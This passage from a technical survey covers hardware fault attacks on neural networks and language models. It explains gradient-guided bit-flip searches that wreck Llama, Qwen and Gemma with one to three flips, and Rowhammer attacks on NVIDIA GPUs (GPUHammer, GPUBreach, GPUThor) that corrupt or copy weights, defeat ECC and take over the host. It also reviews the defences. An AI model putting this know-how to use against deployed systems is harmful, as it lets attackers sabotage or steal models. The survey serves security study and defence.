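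The position of the layer can matter too, because an early error passes through more arithmetic. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 20 bits in the first layer of VGG16, an image classifier, and its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Flipping 20 bits in the last layer left accuracy at 85%. In ResNets, a family of classifiers with shortcuts between layers, however, the most damaging flips were spread fairly evenly through the network.

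### Searching for the most damaging bits

A model has far too many bits to test each one. Rakin and colleagues introduced progressive bit search, which uses gradients to decide which flips are worth testing. The attacker wants to raise the loss L, a measure of how wrong the answers are, with at most N flips:

maximise L(f(x; B′), t), where B′ differs from B in at most N bits

In this formula, f is the model, x is a batch of sample inputs, t is the undamaged model's output for x, and B and B′ are the stored bits before and after the attack. Because t comes from the model itself, the attacker doesn't need correctly labelled data.

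The estimated effect of flipping bit bᵢ is

ΔLᵢ ≈ (1 − 2bᵢ) × ∂L/∂bᵢ

The first factor is 1 when the bit goes from 0 to 1 and −1 when it goes from 1 to 0. The second is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if the bit's value increased slightly. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit is worth 128 times as much as the lowest, so its gradient is 128 times as large. This is why searches of integer models mostly choose top bits.

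In each round, the search picks the highest-scoring bit in each layer, flips it, measures the loss and restores the bit. It then keeps only the flip that raised the loss most and starts the next round from the damaged model. The search has to measure the loss because a gradient predicts it accurately only for tiny changes to a weight, and a flip is a large change. It also has to recompute the gradients each round, since one flip changes how much the next one will raise the loss.

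Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, chosen for the damage they would do, made the network no better than guessing. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 69.8% to 0.1%. ResNet-50 needed 11 such flips and the older AlexNet 17. Flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Before this experiment, engineers could reasonably assume that a network with millions of weights would tolerate any dozen errors.

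### From three flips to one in language models

Calculating gradients takes much more memory than running a model. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for Llama 3 8B at about 68 gigabytes, including 16 for the weights. A search that recalculates gradients after every flip soon uses a lot of computing resources. *GenBFA* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) instead narrows the search to the model's most sensitive weights and uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters promising sets of flips and keeps the most damaging.

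Flipping three bits in an 8-bit Llama 3 8B Instruct cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the damaged model had almost certainly stopped naming any of them. Its perplexity rose from 12.6 to 472,000, worse than picking tokens at random from its vocabulary of about 128,000. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes such output as gibberish that reveals the attack, and presents an attack meant to damage a model while keeping its text fluent.

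Guo and colleagues needed only one flip. They also required the damaged weight to stay within the range of the other weights in its layer, which prevents infinities and defeats a simple check for extreme values. They scored each weight as

score = |∂L/∂w| × the largest change |Δw| that one flip can cause within the range

Suppose the weights of a layer lie between −1 and 1. For an FP16 weight of 0.5, flipping the top exponent bit gives 32,768, which is out of range. Flipping the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.5005, which is allowed but barely changes the weight. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, a change of 1, which is the largest that any allowed single-bit flip can make to this weight.

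The researchers tried the 100 highest-scoring flips one at a time and kept the most damaging one. For Qwen3-14B, which has 14.8 billion weights, this took 18 minutes on one A100 GPU.

| Study | Model | Number format | Flips | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8-bit integer | 3 | 67.3% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | bfloat16 | 1 | 68% | 0% |
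| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8-bit integer | 1 | 69% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | bfloat16 | 1 | 77% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 8-bit integer | 1 | 79% | 8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | bfloat16 | 1 | 72% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 8-bit integer | 5 | 64% | 4% |

Flipping a single bit pushed accuracy below the level of guessing in every bfloat16 test, across seven models and two tasks. In quantized models, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests when the attack could change only the 8-bit weights, and in all 14 when it could also change the few numbers these models keep in floating point.

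Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs on only 100 questions, and they appear to have chosen the worst flip using the same questions. That could exaggerate a small effect, but it can't explain a fall from 77% to 0%. Flips chosen on MMLU also cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on other tests, from 23% to 0% on school mathematics problems and from 79% to 32% on easy science questions.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen-1.8B still had 94% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive after 500 of its sign bits were flipped. In their own search, they found a single bit flip that reduced the same model's accuracy on that task to 0.

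### How damaging a typical chosen flip is

These results describe the worst flip that a search found. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested 64 candidate flips from each of five search methods, one at a time, restoring the model between tests. The table gives the number of flips, out of 64, that at least halved accuracy on MMLU.

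| Model | Accuracy before | Search from *GenBFA* | Progressive bit search | Search from *Invisible Hands* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 62 | 44 | 1 |

The low figures for Llama-2 understate the damage. It scored only 47.1% to begin with, so falling to the 25% expected from guessing is a drop of less than half. Of the 64 flips from the *GenBFA* search, 61 raised its perplexity above 1,000. Gemma-2-2B does seem tougher. None of the flips from that search raised its perplexity above 100, although progressive bit search still found three that did serious damage. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that Gemma has less extreme activations, which would fit Liu and Chen's explanation.

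Accuracy also did not reflect all of the damage. At least 14 of the flips found by progressive bit search made Llama-2 give the same answer to more than half of the questions, but its accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 chosen bits with 15 random ones in the compressed files that many people use to run language models at home. Mean accuracy was 5.2% for the most damaging group of chosen bits and 57.3% for the random ones. This is weaker evidence because the paper mentions "500-bit flip units" without making clear how many flips produced each average.

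### Random flips

Stray particles and failing memory cells flip bits at random. To find out how often such flips ruin a model, Liu and Chen gave every bit of OPT-125M's 8-bit weights a 0.03% chance of flipping and repeated this with 500 random seeds. The model has about 680 million such bits, so each run flipped about 200,000. Even so, most runs left perplexity close to normal. In 26 of the 500 runs it rose above 100, the researchers' threshold for catastrophic failure, and the worst run reached 6,442.

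They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% |

When Liu and Chen instead used progressive bit search on these models and four others, 2 to 18 flips were enough to cross the same threshold.

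In the random failures they examined, the researchers could isolate one flip that caused the collapse by itself, so the sheer number of flips was not the cause. If all 26 failures of OPT-125M came from such a flip, the model would have roughly 180 fatal bits among its 680 million, and a single random flip would hit one about once in four million tries. By the same reasoning, Llama-2-7B would have about three fatal bits among 52 billion.

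That result is hard to reconcile with the 61 flips that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. An estimate based on one failure in 1,000 trials is rough, but the difference probably has more to do with how each team quantized the weights. Wang and colleagues used one scale factor for a whole matrix, so a flipped sign bit could change any weight by as much as the largest weight in the matrix. Liu and Chen used a separate scale factor for each output, which keeps most changes smaller.

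Random flips are also much more dangerous in models whose weights are not 8-bit. In a 16-bit floating-point model, one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so 11 random flips are more likely than not to hit at least one. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping this bit in a single randomly chosen weight was enough to make a floating-point ResNet-18 fail.

Quantized models also contain some floating-point numbers. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, 64 random flips across all the parameters reduced four language models to random guessing in up to 12.5% of runs. In these models, each group of 32 weights shares a 16-bit floating-point scale. Sixty-four random flips have about a one-in-five chance of hitting the top exponent bit of one of these scales, and such a flip would normally multiply all 32 weights by 65,536. This probably explains why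 so few flips did more harm than the millions in the trials by Liu and Chen, who did not flip bits in the scales.

### Attacking without the weights

In their searches, Rakin, Das, Guo and their colleagues assume a white-box attacker who has the victim model's exact weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but a company that adapts one usually keeps the adapted weights secret.

Almalky and colleagues search a public model with the same design as the victim. They look for the layer that changes the spread of the activations most. Within that layer, they score each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of the activations it is applied to, then test the top bits of the highest-scoring weights. The scoring requires no gradients. They tried the method on six open models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats and found that the same locations remained vulnerable whatever task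 the victim performed.

This method is most plausible when the victim is an adapted version of the public model, because adapting a model usually changes its weights only slightly. A company that trained the same design from scratch would have entirely different weights, and there is little reason to expect the locations to match. The method also seems to need more than one flip in most cases. In Wang and colleagues' tests, only one of its 64 candidates halved accuracy on Llama-2, and only one did so on Mistral.

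Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that bit locations found in one model also work in models built on it. Developers often build models that understand images by attaching a vision component to an existing language model and training the combination further. The researchers took the locations they had found in the original language models and flipped the same bits in nine such combined models, without a new search. All 64 flips from the *GenBFA* search on Llama-2 at least halved the accuracy of the models built on Llama-2.

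CoarseHammer, the attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, works without knowing the model's weights or having any data. It targets the few numbers that quantized models keep in a more precise format. In image classifiers these are mainly the biases, constants that a layer adds to its outputs, which many programs store as 32-bit integers. In language models they are mainly the normalization weights, which rescale the activations between layers and often stay in floating point. In the language models tested, these numbers make up less than 0.04% of the bits, so random flips almost never hit them.

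A flip in a bias can do great harm because the layer adds the bias whatever the input, and the highest bit of a 32-bit integer is worth about two billion steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit integer. In ResNet-18, one random flip among these more precise numbers cut accuracy by 75 percentage points in the median trial and changed more than half of the activations by over 10%. A random flip among the 8-bit weights typically had no effect on accuracy and changed about 1% of the activations.

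CoarseHammer therefore flips any bits in these groups, in any order. Within 32 flips, it reduced six classifiers, five for images and one for spoken commands, to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs. Within 64 flips, it did the same to four language models in at least 81.5% of runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the hardest of the four to degrade, and the median successful run needed 24 flips to lower its MMLU score from 60.4% to 25% or less. The attacker needs more flips than Guo and colleagues did because many land on fraction bits, which barely change a floating-point number.

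The attacker still has to know the model's design. Many of the timing and power attacks in the earlier sections recover the design but not the weights, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to ruin the model.

### Choosing the bit and the moment

Most of these simulations also let the attacker flip any bit, which real memory does not allow. *DeepHammer* (2020) was an early exception. It starts with a map of the cells that can be flipped in a particular memory module, then works down the ranking of bits, skipping any that don't match a flippable cell, until accuracy has fallen far enough.

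The study of CoarseHammer includes a calculation of how much this restriction matters. Suppose each memory cell can flip with probability p, and the attacker has tested m pages of memory (blocks of 4,096 bytes) and can place any page of the model on any of them. If the attack needs r particular bits, each on a different page, the chance that all of them can flip is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

If any of L target bits spread over C pages will do, the chance that at least one can flip is

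P = 1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C)

With one gigabyte of tested memory and only one flippable cell in 100 million, the chance of placing one particular bit is 0.26%. Placing 28 particular bits is practically impossible, with a chance of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. The chance of landing one or more flips anywhere in CoarseHammer's targets is at least 94.8% for each of the six classifiers.

The odds depend heavily on the memory. The researchers also ran their attack on a real server and found about 37 flippable bits per million in its main memory. At that rate, the first formula gives an attacker a better than 99.9% chance of placing one chosen bit, but only about one chance in 4,000 of placing all 13 that Rakin and colleagues used on ResNet-18. A search restricted to flippable bits, as in *DeepHammer*, would do better, since it can replace the bits that don't fit. Reducing an attack from three flips to one therefore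 matters much more than it may seem.

In the researchers' simulations of memory with one flippable cell in 100 million, CoarseHammer reduced classifiers' accuracy to chance level in up to 84% of runs, while progressive bit search and *DeepHammer* never did.

| Study | What the attacker knows about the weights | Data used in the search | Bits that must flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | Exact values | A batch of sample inputs | Each chosen bit |
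| *DeepHammer* | Exact values | Test inputs | Chosen from those the memory can flip |
| Das and colleagues | Exact values | Sample inputs | Each chosen bit |
| Guo and colleagues | Exact values | 200 examples | Usually one chosen bit |
| Almalky and colleagues | A public model of the same design | Any public text | Each chosen bit |
| Wang and colleagues, on combined models | The public language model inside | Public text or none | One chosen bit |
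| CoarseHammer | Only the design | None | Any bits in certain groups |

The simulations usually also assume that the attacker can choose when to flip the bits. All the flips are made before the test begins, and the model has not changed since the search for which bits to flip. If a company keeps training its model on new data, the weights change and the old list of bits becomes out of date.

CoarseHammer's targets stay the same during such training. The researchers trained the six classifiers for another 50 passes through the data and flipped up to four bits at the start of each pass. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing at some point in every run on four of the classifiers and in 92% of runs on ResNet-18. ResNet-50 stayed above that level in more than half of its runs because the training repaired part of the damage between flips.

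## Flipping bits in real GPU memory

To flip a model's bits on a real GPU, an attacker has to find memory cells that will flip and then get the victim's data into them. Researchers have done both with Rowhammer, first in the main memory of ordinary computers and, since 2025, in GPU memory.

### How Rowhammer works

The charge that stores each bit in DRAM leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly by reading its bits and writing them back. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar timed memory accesses on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found that it refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds.

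Before a chip can read anything in a row, it has to open the whole row. Each opening drains a little charge from nearby rows. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip its bit. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back at full strength. The weakest cell the researchers found on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 openings.

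Cells that hold charge to represent a 1 flip from 1 to 0, while those that hold charge to represent a 0 flip from 0 to 1. An attacker must therefore find a weak cell that flips in the direction they need.

Memory makers have built in a defence called target row refresh. A circuit in the memory chip tracks rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000, it can track about 16 rows in each bank, a section of the chip that opens one row at a time. Attackers therefore also open many decoy rows so that the circuit misses the row next to their target.

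Decoys use up much of the time between refreshes. In the *GPUHammer* experiments, the A6000 allowed about 393,000 row openings per refresh period. Split equally among 24 rows, that is about 16,400 each, not much more than the weakest cell needed to flip. Any cell that could withstand more than that was safe from this attack.

### Eight flips on an RTX A6000

Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks on each of three GPUs, for 30 hours per bank, with ECC off. The A6000 and a laptop RTX 3080 both use GDDR6 memory, while the A100, a data-centre GPU, uses HBM2e. The A6000 had eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four banks. The other two GPUs had none.

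The researchers then used four of the flips against image classifiers. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU. The attacker found a weak cell in his own memory and released the block that contained it, and the victim's program then received that block for its weights. The attack depended on a memory manager called RAPIDS, which reuses released memory immediately. NVIDIA's standard method waits longer, and the researchers did not try the attack with it.

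All four flips changed a 0 to a 1. The five classifiers used 16-bit floating-point weights. The researchers made 50 attempts per flip on each model, moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result.

| Flip | Bit of the weight that it hit | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after the worst attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Top exponent bit | 71.26% | 0.08% |
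| D3 | Top exponent bit | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| B1 | Lowest fraction bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| B2 | Seventh-lowest fraction bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |

With D1 and D3, the classifiers did no better than guessing. This agrees with the simulations of flips in the top exponent bit and confirms that a single flip in real GPU memory can do this kind of damage.

### Why 50 attempts are not 50 random flips

Suppose each flip is equally likely to hit any of a weight's 16 bits and always goes in the needed direction. The chance of hitting the top exponent bit at least once in n flips is then

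1 − (15/16)ⁿ

This gives 40% for 8 flips and 96% for 50. But the 50 attempts in the experiment were not independent in this way, because a weak cell stays where it is and 16-bit weights always start at an even-numbered byte. Moving the model therefore changes which weight the cell holds, but not which bit of that weight. D1 and D3 hit the top exponent bit every time, while B1 and B2 could never have hit it.

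The formula is more useful for counting different weak cells. Six of the eight cells flipped from 0 to 1, so the formula gives a 32% chance that at least one would hit the top exponent bit, and two did. Weak cells may not be evenly spread within a byte, since seven of the eight were in the lowest bit or the two highest bits, but eight cells are too few to establish a pattern.

The damage also depends on the number format. The top exponent bit is in the same place in bfloat16 as in FP16, so D1 and D3 would have hit it there too. In 32-bit floating-point weights, none of the flips hit the top exponent bit, which limited the damage.

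Even when a flip hits the right bit, the damage depends on which weight that bit belongs to. With D1, the five models had lost an average of 20% of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. The gradient-guided searches used in simulations could choose a damaging weight in advance, but an attacker with eight weak cells would rarely be able to get the chosen bit stored in one of them.

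### From one flip to all of the GPU's memory

A flipped weight only makes a model worse. A flip in a page table can also let an attacker copy the model.

Each page table entry maps one of a program's addresses to a physical location, stored in units of 4,096 bytes. Flipping the bit worth 4,096 units moves that location by 4,096 × 4,096 bytes, or 16 megabytes. In the *GPUBreach* attack, Lin and colleagues arranged for one of the attacker's page tables to be at the new location. The attacker's program could then edit that table like ordinary data and make its entries point anywhere in the GPU's memory.

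This attack depends less on the exact position of a flip than an attack on a chosen weight does, because it can use many of the bits in an entry. Hammering six banks of an A6000 produced 34 flips, nine of them suitable. Finding a suitable cell took about three hours on average, and the attack then took less than 20 seconds.

The attacker could then copy data or corrupt it. To test copying, the researchers tried to steal encryption keys that stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and caught 44 in 1,000 attempts. A model's weights are a much easier target because they stay in place. Copying about 16 gigabytes of language model weights took a minute and a half. The copied bytes were exact, but the researchers did not rebuild a working model from them.

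To test corruption, they altered the branch in NVIDIA's library code mentioned earlier. This ruined all five image classifiers they tried but changed running time by less than 7%. The choice of branch mattered as much as the choice of bit does in the simulations. In 1,000 random attempts, they found no branch that damaged every model, but a systematic search found one in under two hours.

The researchers also took control of the host. The IOMMU lets a GPU read and write only the parts of the host's memory that it needs, including buffers through which it sends messages to its driver. The driver did not check these messages properly, so false ones let the attacker write to memory that was supposed to be out of reach.

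Two other attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also corrupted the tables that translate GPU addresses and took over the host. Both work only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default in computers' start-up settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GeForge targets the page directory, which holds the locations of the page tables. It produced 202 bit flips on an A6000, a workstation card, and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

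### Reading weights through flips

Rowhammer can also reveal data without corrupting a page table. Whether a weak cell flips depends partly on the bits in nearby rows. In an attack called RAMBleed, the attacker arranges for the victim's data to sit near a weak cell in the attacker's own memory, hammers that cell repeatedly, and infers a neighbouring bit from how often the cell flips. The attack changes only the attacker's memory, so the victim's model keeps working.

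DeepSteal, the earlier attack that recovered part of a model's weights, used Rowhammer to read bits from an ordinary processor's memory. Nobody appears to have done the same on a GPU. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues measured how nearby data affected two of the weak memory cells they had found, one that flipped from 0 to 1 and one that flipped from 1 to 0. They found a clear effect and suggested that an attacker could use it to read GPU memory, but they did not try this.

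RAMBleed is slow because each cell reveals only the bits near it, and a model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. A page-table attack is far more useful to a thief where it works. RAMBleed would matter more on systems that protect their page tables but not the data around them.

### How error correction can make a false repair

The GPU attacks described so far all failed if ECC was on, because it corrected their single-bit flips. These GPUs use a type of code that corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two. A textbook version numbers the bits in each block and sets the extra bits so that the XOR of the position numbers of all the 1 bits is zero. It also adds one more bit to make the total number of 1s even.

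If one bit flips, the XOR becomes that bit's position number and the number of 1s becomes odd, so the memory controller can flip that bit back. If two bits flip, the XOR is not zero but the number of 1s is still even, so the controller can detect the error but can't locate the flipped bits. Three flips make the number of 1s odd again, so they can look like a single error somewhere else.

| Wrong bits | XOR of their positions | Number of 1s | What the controller does | Result |
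|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 | Correct data |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | Even | Reports an error it can't repair | Detected damage |
| 3, 5 and 9 | 15 | Odd | Flips bit 15 | Four wrong bits, recorded as a repair |

The last case is silent data corruption. NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code (ECC), but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the GPU's behaviour that each block has 16 bytes of data and one byte of ECC. An attacker needs at least three flips in the same 16 bytes to corrupt data without ECC detecting it. The original attack produced only 16 flips in a gigabyte, so it had almost no chance of getting three in the same block.

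### GPUThor

GPUThor, published in August 2026, makes far more cells flip than earlier attacks did. Those attacks opened the row near the target and the decoy rows equally often. GPUThor opens the row near the target much more often than the decoys, about 110,000 times per refresh period, which is 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. This was possible because the researchers found a way to stop the GPU from merging repeated requests for the same row, as it normally does. They also found that the built-in defence acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed.

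They tested four cards with ECC off, hammering each of four banks per card for 24 hours. They also ran the older attack on the same cards for comparison.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 |
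| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many flips compares GPUThor on the A5000 with the published result for GPUHammer on the A6000. On the same card, GPUThor produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. An attack on page tables that took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer, including the search for weak cells, took 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

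GPUThor also makes the simulated attacks on weights more realistic. Suppose an attacker has tested one gigabyte of memory and can move the model in steps of 4,096 bytes. By the placement formula in the previous section, the chance of getting one particular bit onto a weak cell is about 0.05% at GPUHammer's published rate and about 97% at GPUThor's rate on the same card. The real chances are lower because a cell flips in only one direction. Even so, the single chosen flips that ruined language models in simulation now look feasible on these cards with ECC off. The researchers used GPUThor against page tables rather than weights, so they did not test this.

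### What happened with ECC on

The researchers could switch ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. The other cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers change the setting. With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one silent error from a triple flip. Without ECC, four banks had produced more than 57,000 flips, all silent, so ECC prevented nearly all of the silent corruption.

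Detected errors also do harm because, on these cards, each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. The A6000 had about one an hour. If each reset takes 18 minutes, the average from an earlier study, the GPU would be down for about five and a half hours a day. A co-tenant could therefore shut down a service without changing its weights. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card also reported itself as defective and qualified for a free replacement.

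Lin and colleagues also took control of the host with ECC on. They used the silent error to corrupt a page table entry, much as they could with ECC off, and this worked even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also in useful positions. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, and the attack needed less than 1 millisecond to take over the host. The attack using detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, and it assumed the attacker already knew a certain address in the host's memory.

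The preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes. In these tests, the attacker was the card's only user, which made the memory layout predictable. Other users' programs would make it harder to predict, so the result is good evidence that a malicious program can escape from an ECC-protected GPU to its host, but weaker evidence that one cloud customer could steal another's model this way. The evidence for the silent version is also limited to a single error, found by testing four of the card's 384 banks. The other banks probably contain more such errors, but one error is too few to estimate how many.

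| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off | What it corrupts | Works with ECC on? | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Weights | No | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 18 | Page directory | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Page tables | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Page tables | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Page tables | Yes | Yes, but only with a silent error if ECC is also on |

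The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gave control of the host on all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

ECC may not stop attackers from reading bits through Rowhammer either. The researchers noticed that a program took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when ECC corrected one of its bits. An attacker using RAMBleed only has to learn whether a cell flipped, and this delay would reveal that even though ECC had repaired the data. The researchers used the delay to find weak cells and did not try to read anyone's data with it.

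### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of ECC

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn on ECC on workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The advice was sound against the attacks known at the time. NVIDIA issued another notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. It recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error records and restricting untrusted programs, The Next Web reports. The GPUThor researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

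Error records can give warning of an attack, because it causes many corrected errors before it causes a silent one. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stopped counting. The counter also records a triple flip as an ordinary correction. Operators should therefore look for a sudden rise in the count and not rely on the total.

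ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on these cards, or 3 gigabytes of the A6000's 48. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine learning programs and a loss of up to 12% of memory bandwidth. These losses are modest for a company serving a valuable model, but a cloud provider that leaves ECC off can offer slightly faster cards with more usable memory. Its customers then bear the risk, and some, like the researchers, can't turn ECC on themselves.

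In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues suggest two software changes that could also help. NVIDIA could keep page tables away from users' data, so that no program could hammer the rows beside them, and it could make its driver check every message from the GPU. Neither change would stop bit flips in the weights, but they would make it much harder to use a memory fault to commit theft or take control of the host.

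### HBM and newer GPUs

Nobody has yet published a successful Rowhammer attack on the HBM in a data-centre GPU. GPUHammer found no bit flips on the A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which has HBM2. GPUThor also found no flips on an RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), on newer cards with GDDR6, or on two cards of the same generation as the vulnerable ones, an A10 and a laptop RTX 3080. These smaller tests covered one gigabyte on each card.

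HBM cells can still flip. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment that drove HBM2 chips directly from a test board and caused flips after about 20,000 row openings. GPUThor made more than five times that many openings on GDDR6. The lack of flips on HBM cards may therefore be due more to their built-in defences, or to attack patterns designed for GDDR6, than to sturdier cells.

HBM2e and later versions, and the newer GDDR7, also have error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips from researchers. This correction makes an attack harder, but Rowhammer has already defeated this kind of correction in DDR5, the main memory of current servers. The A100 and later server GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that encountered it, which would make it harder for a co-tenant to shut down the whole card. Confinement would not help against triple flips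 that are mistaken for corrected errors. Some press reports concluded from this that GPUThor threatens the A100, but no one has produced a single flip on that GPU.

How a server GPU is shared may matter more than its memory type. MIG gives each customer separate memory channels, and confidential computing gives one customer the whole GPU. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues expect both to prevent attacks on another customer's weights, because the attacker and the victim no longer share a memory bank. It is unknown whether an attacker could still corrupt his own page tables in these modes.

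More thorough defences count how often programs open each row, or make the memory controller pause for extra refreshes after a certain number of openings. These extra refreshes, called refresh management, may already protect some GDDR6X chips. They can also leak information, and *Not so Refreshing*, by Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, uses them as a side channel on GPUs.

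## Forced faults and malicious circuits in test chips

Rowhammer changes data stored in memory. An attacker can also disturb a chip while it calculates, by interfering with its voltage or clock, or by aiming a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at it. A supplier can build the fault into the chip in advance. Researchers have tried both kinds of attack in the lab, mostly on small chips that they fully controlled.

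### How a late signal becomes a wrong number

A chip works in time with a clock. At each tick, registers pass their contents into a block of logic, and at the next tick other registers capture the result. The result is correct only if

clock period ≥ time through the logic + time the register needs to capture the result

Transistors switch more slowly when the voltage drops, so signals take longer to get through the logic. An early clock tick gives signals less time to get through. In either case, a register may capture an unfinished result.

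A simple adder computes 127 + 1 (01111111 + 00000001 in binary) by passing a carry from one position to the next. The correct result is 10000000, but if the clock ticks when only the four lowest positions are finished, the register captures 01110000, which is 112 instead of 128. Multipliers consist largely of adders, and their high bits also tend to settle last, so a late signal often corrupts the bits with the largest place values.

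In a processor, the data that arrives late may be an instruction. The processor may then execute a different instruction that has no effect, as if it had skipped the correct one.

Laser light aimed at chosen transistors frees electric charge in the silicon, so a transistor that should be off briefly conducts. *DeepLaser* (2018) describes lasers as the most precise of the common methods, able to flip single bits. According to *SNIFF* (2020), voltage and clock faults need only inexpensive equipment but have limited precision, while electromagnetic pulses are more localised. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) adds that clock faults are more predictable than voltage faults but require access to the circuit that distributes the clock.

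A wrong product usually affects only one inference, unlike a weight flipped by Rowhammer. The stored weights remain intact, so comparing them with a clean copy afterwards won't detect the fault. Error-correcting code in memory won't detect it either, because the chip stores the wrong product with a valid code. However, lasers and electromagnetic pulses can also flip stored bits, and a fault while the weights are loading can last as long as the model stays in memory.

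### Microcontrollers and small accelerators

Most of the evidence comes from very small devices. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier physical attacks on embedded neural networks. Twelve used microcontrollers, four used FPGAs and one used a commercial accelerator.

*DeepLaser* used a laser to make an 8-bit microcontroller skip instructions as it ran activation functions, the steps that follow the multiplications in a layer. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports that faults in up to 40% of a layer's neurons were needed to make half the answers wrong. The researchers had used the laser only on single activation functions and simulated the effect on a whole network.

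A single fault can corrupt a network's output if it occurs in the last step. Hommes and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Fukuda and colleagues on another 8-bit microcontroller. A clock fault stopped the final loop, which turns the network's scores into probabilities, after it had processed only the first class. The network then assigned every input to that class.

Bhasin and Picek fired electromagnetic pulses at Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial plug-in accelerator for running image models. They did not know its internal design, but 21% of the pulses caused a wrong classification. Lee and colleagues report that clock faults in 0.1% of cycles significantly reduced the accuracy of a network on an FPGA, although the attackers did not know the model.

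### One FPGA user against another

An attacker can also cause faults through an FPGA's shared power supply by filling their part of the chip with circuits that waste power. Switching these circuits on together lowers the voltage in a neighbouring user's circuits.

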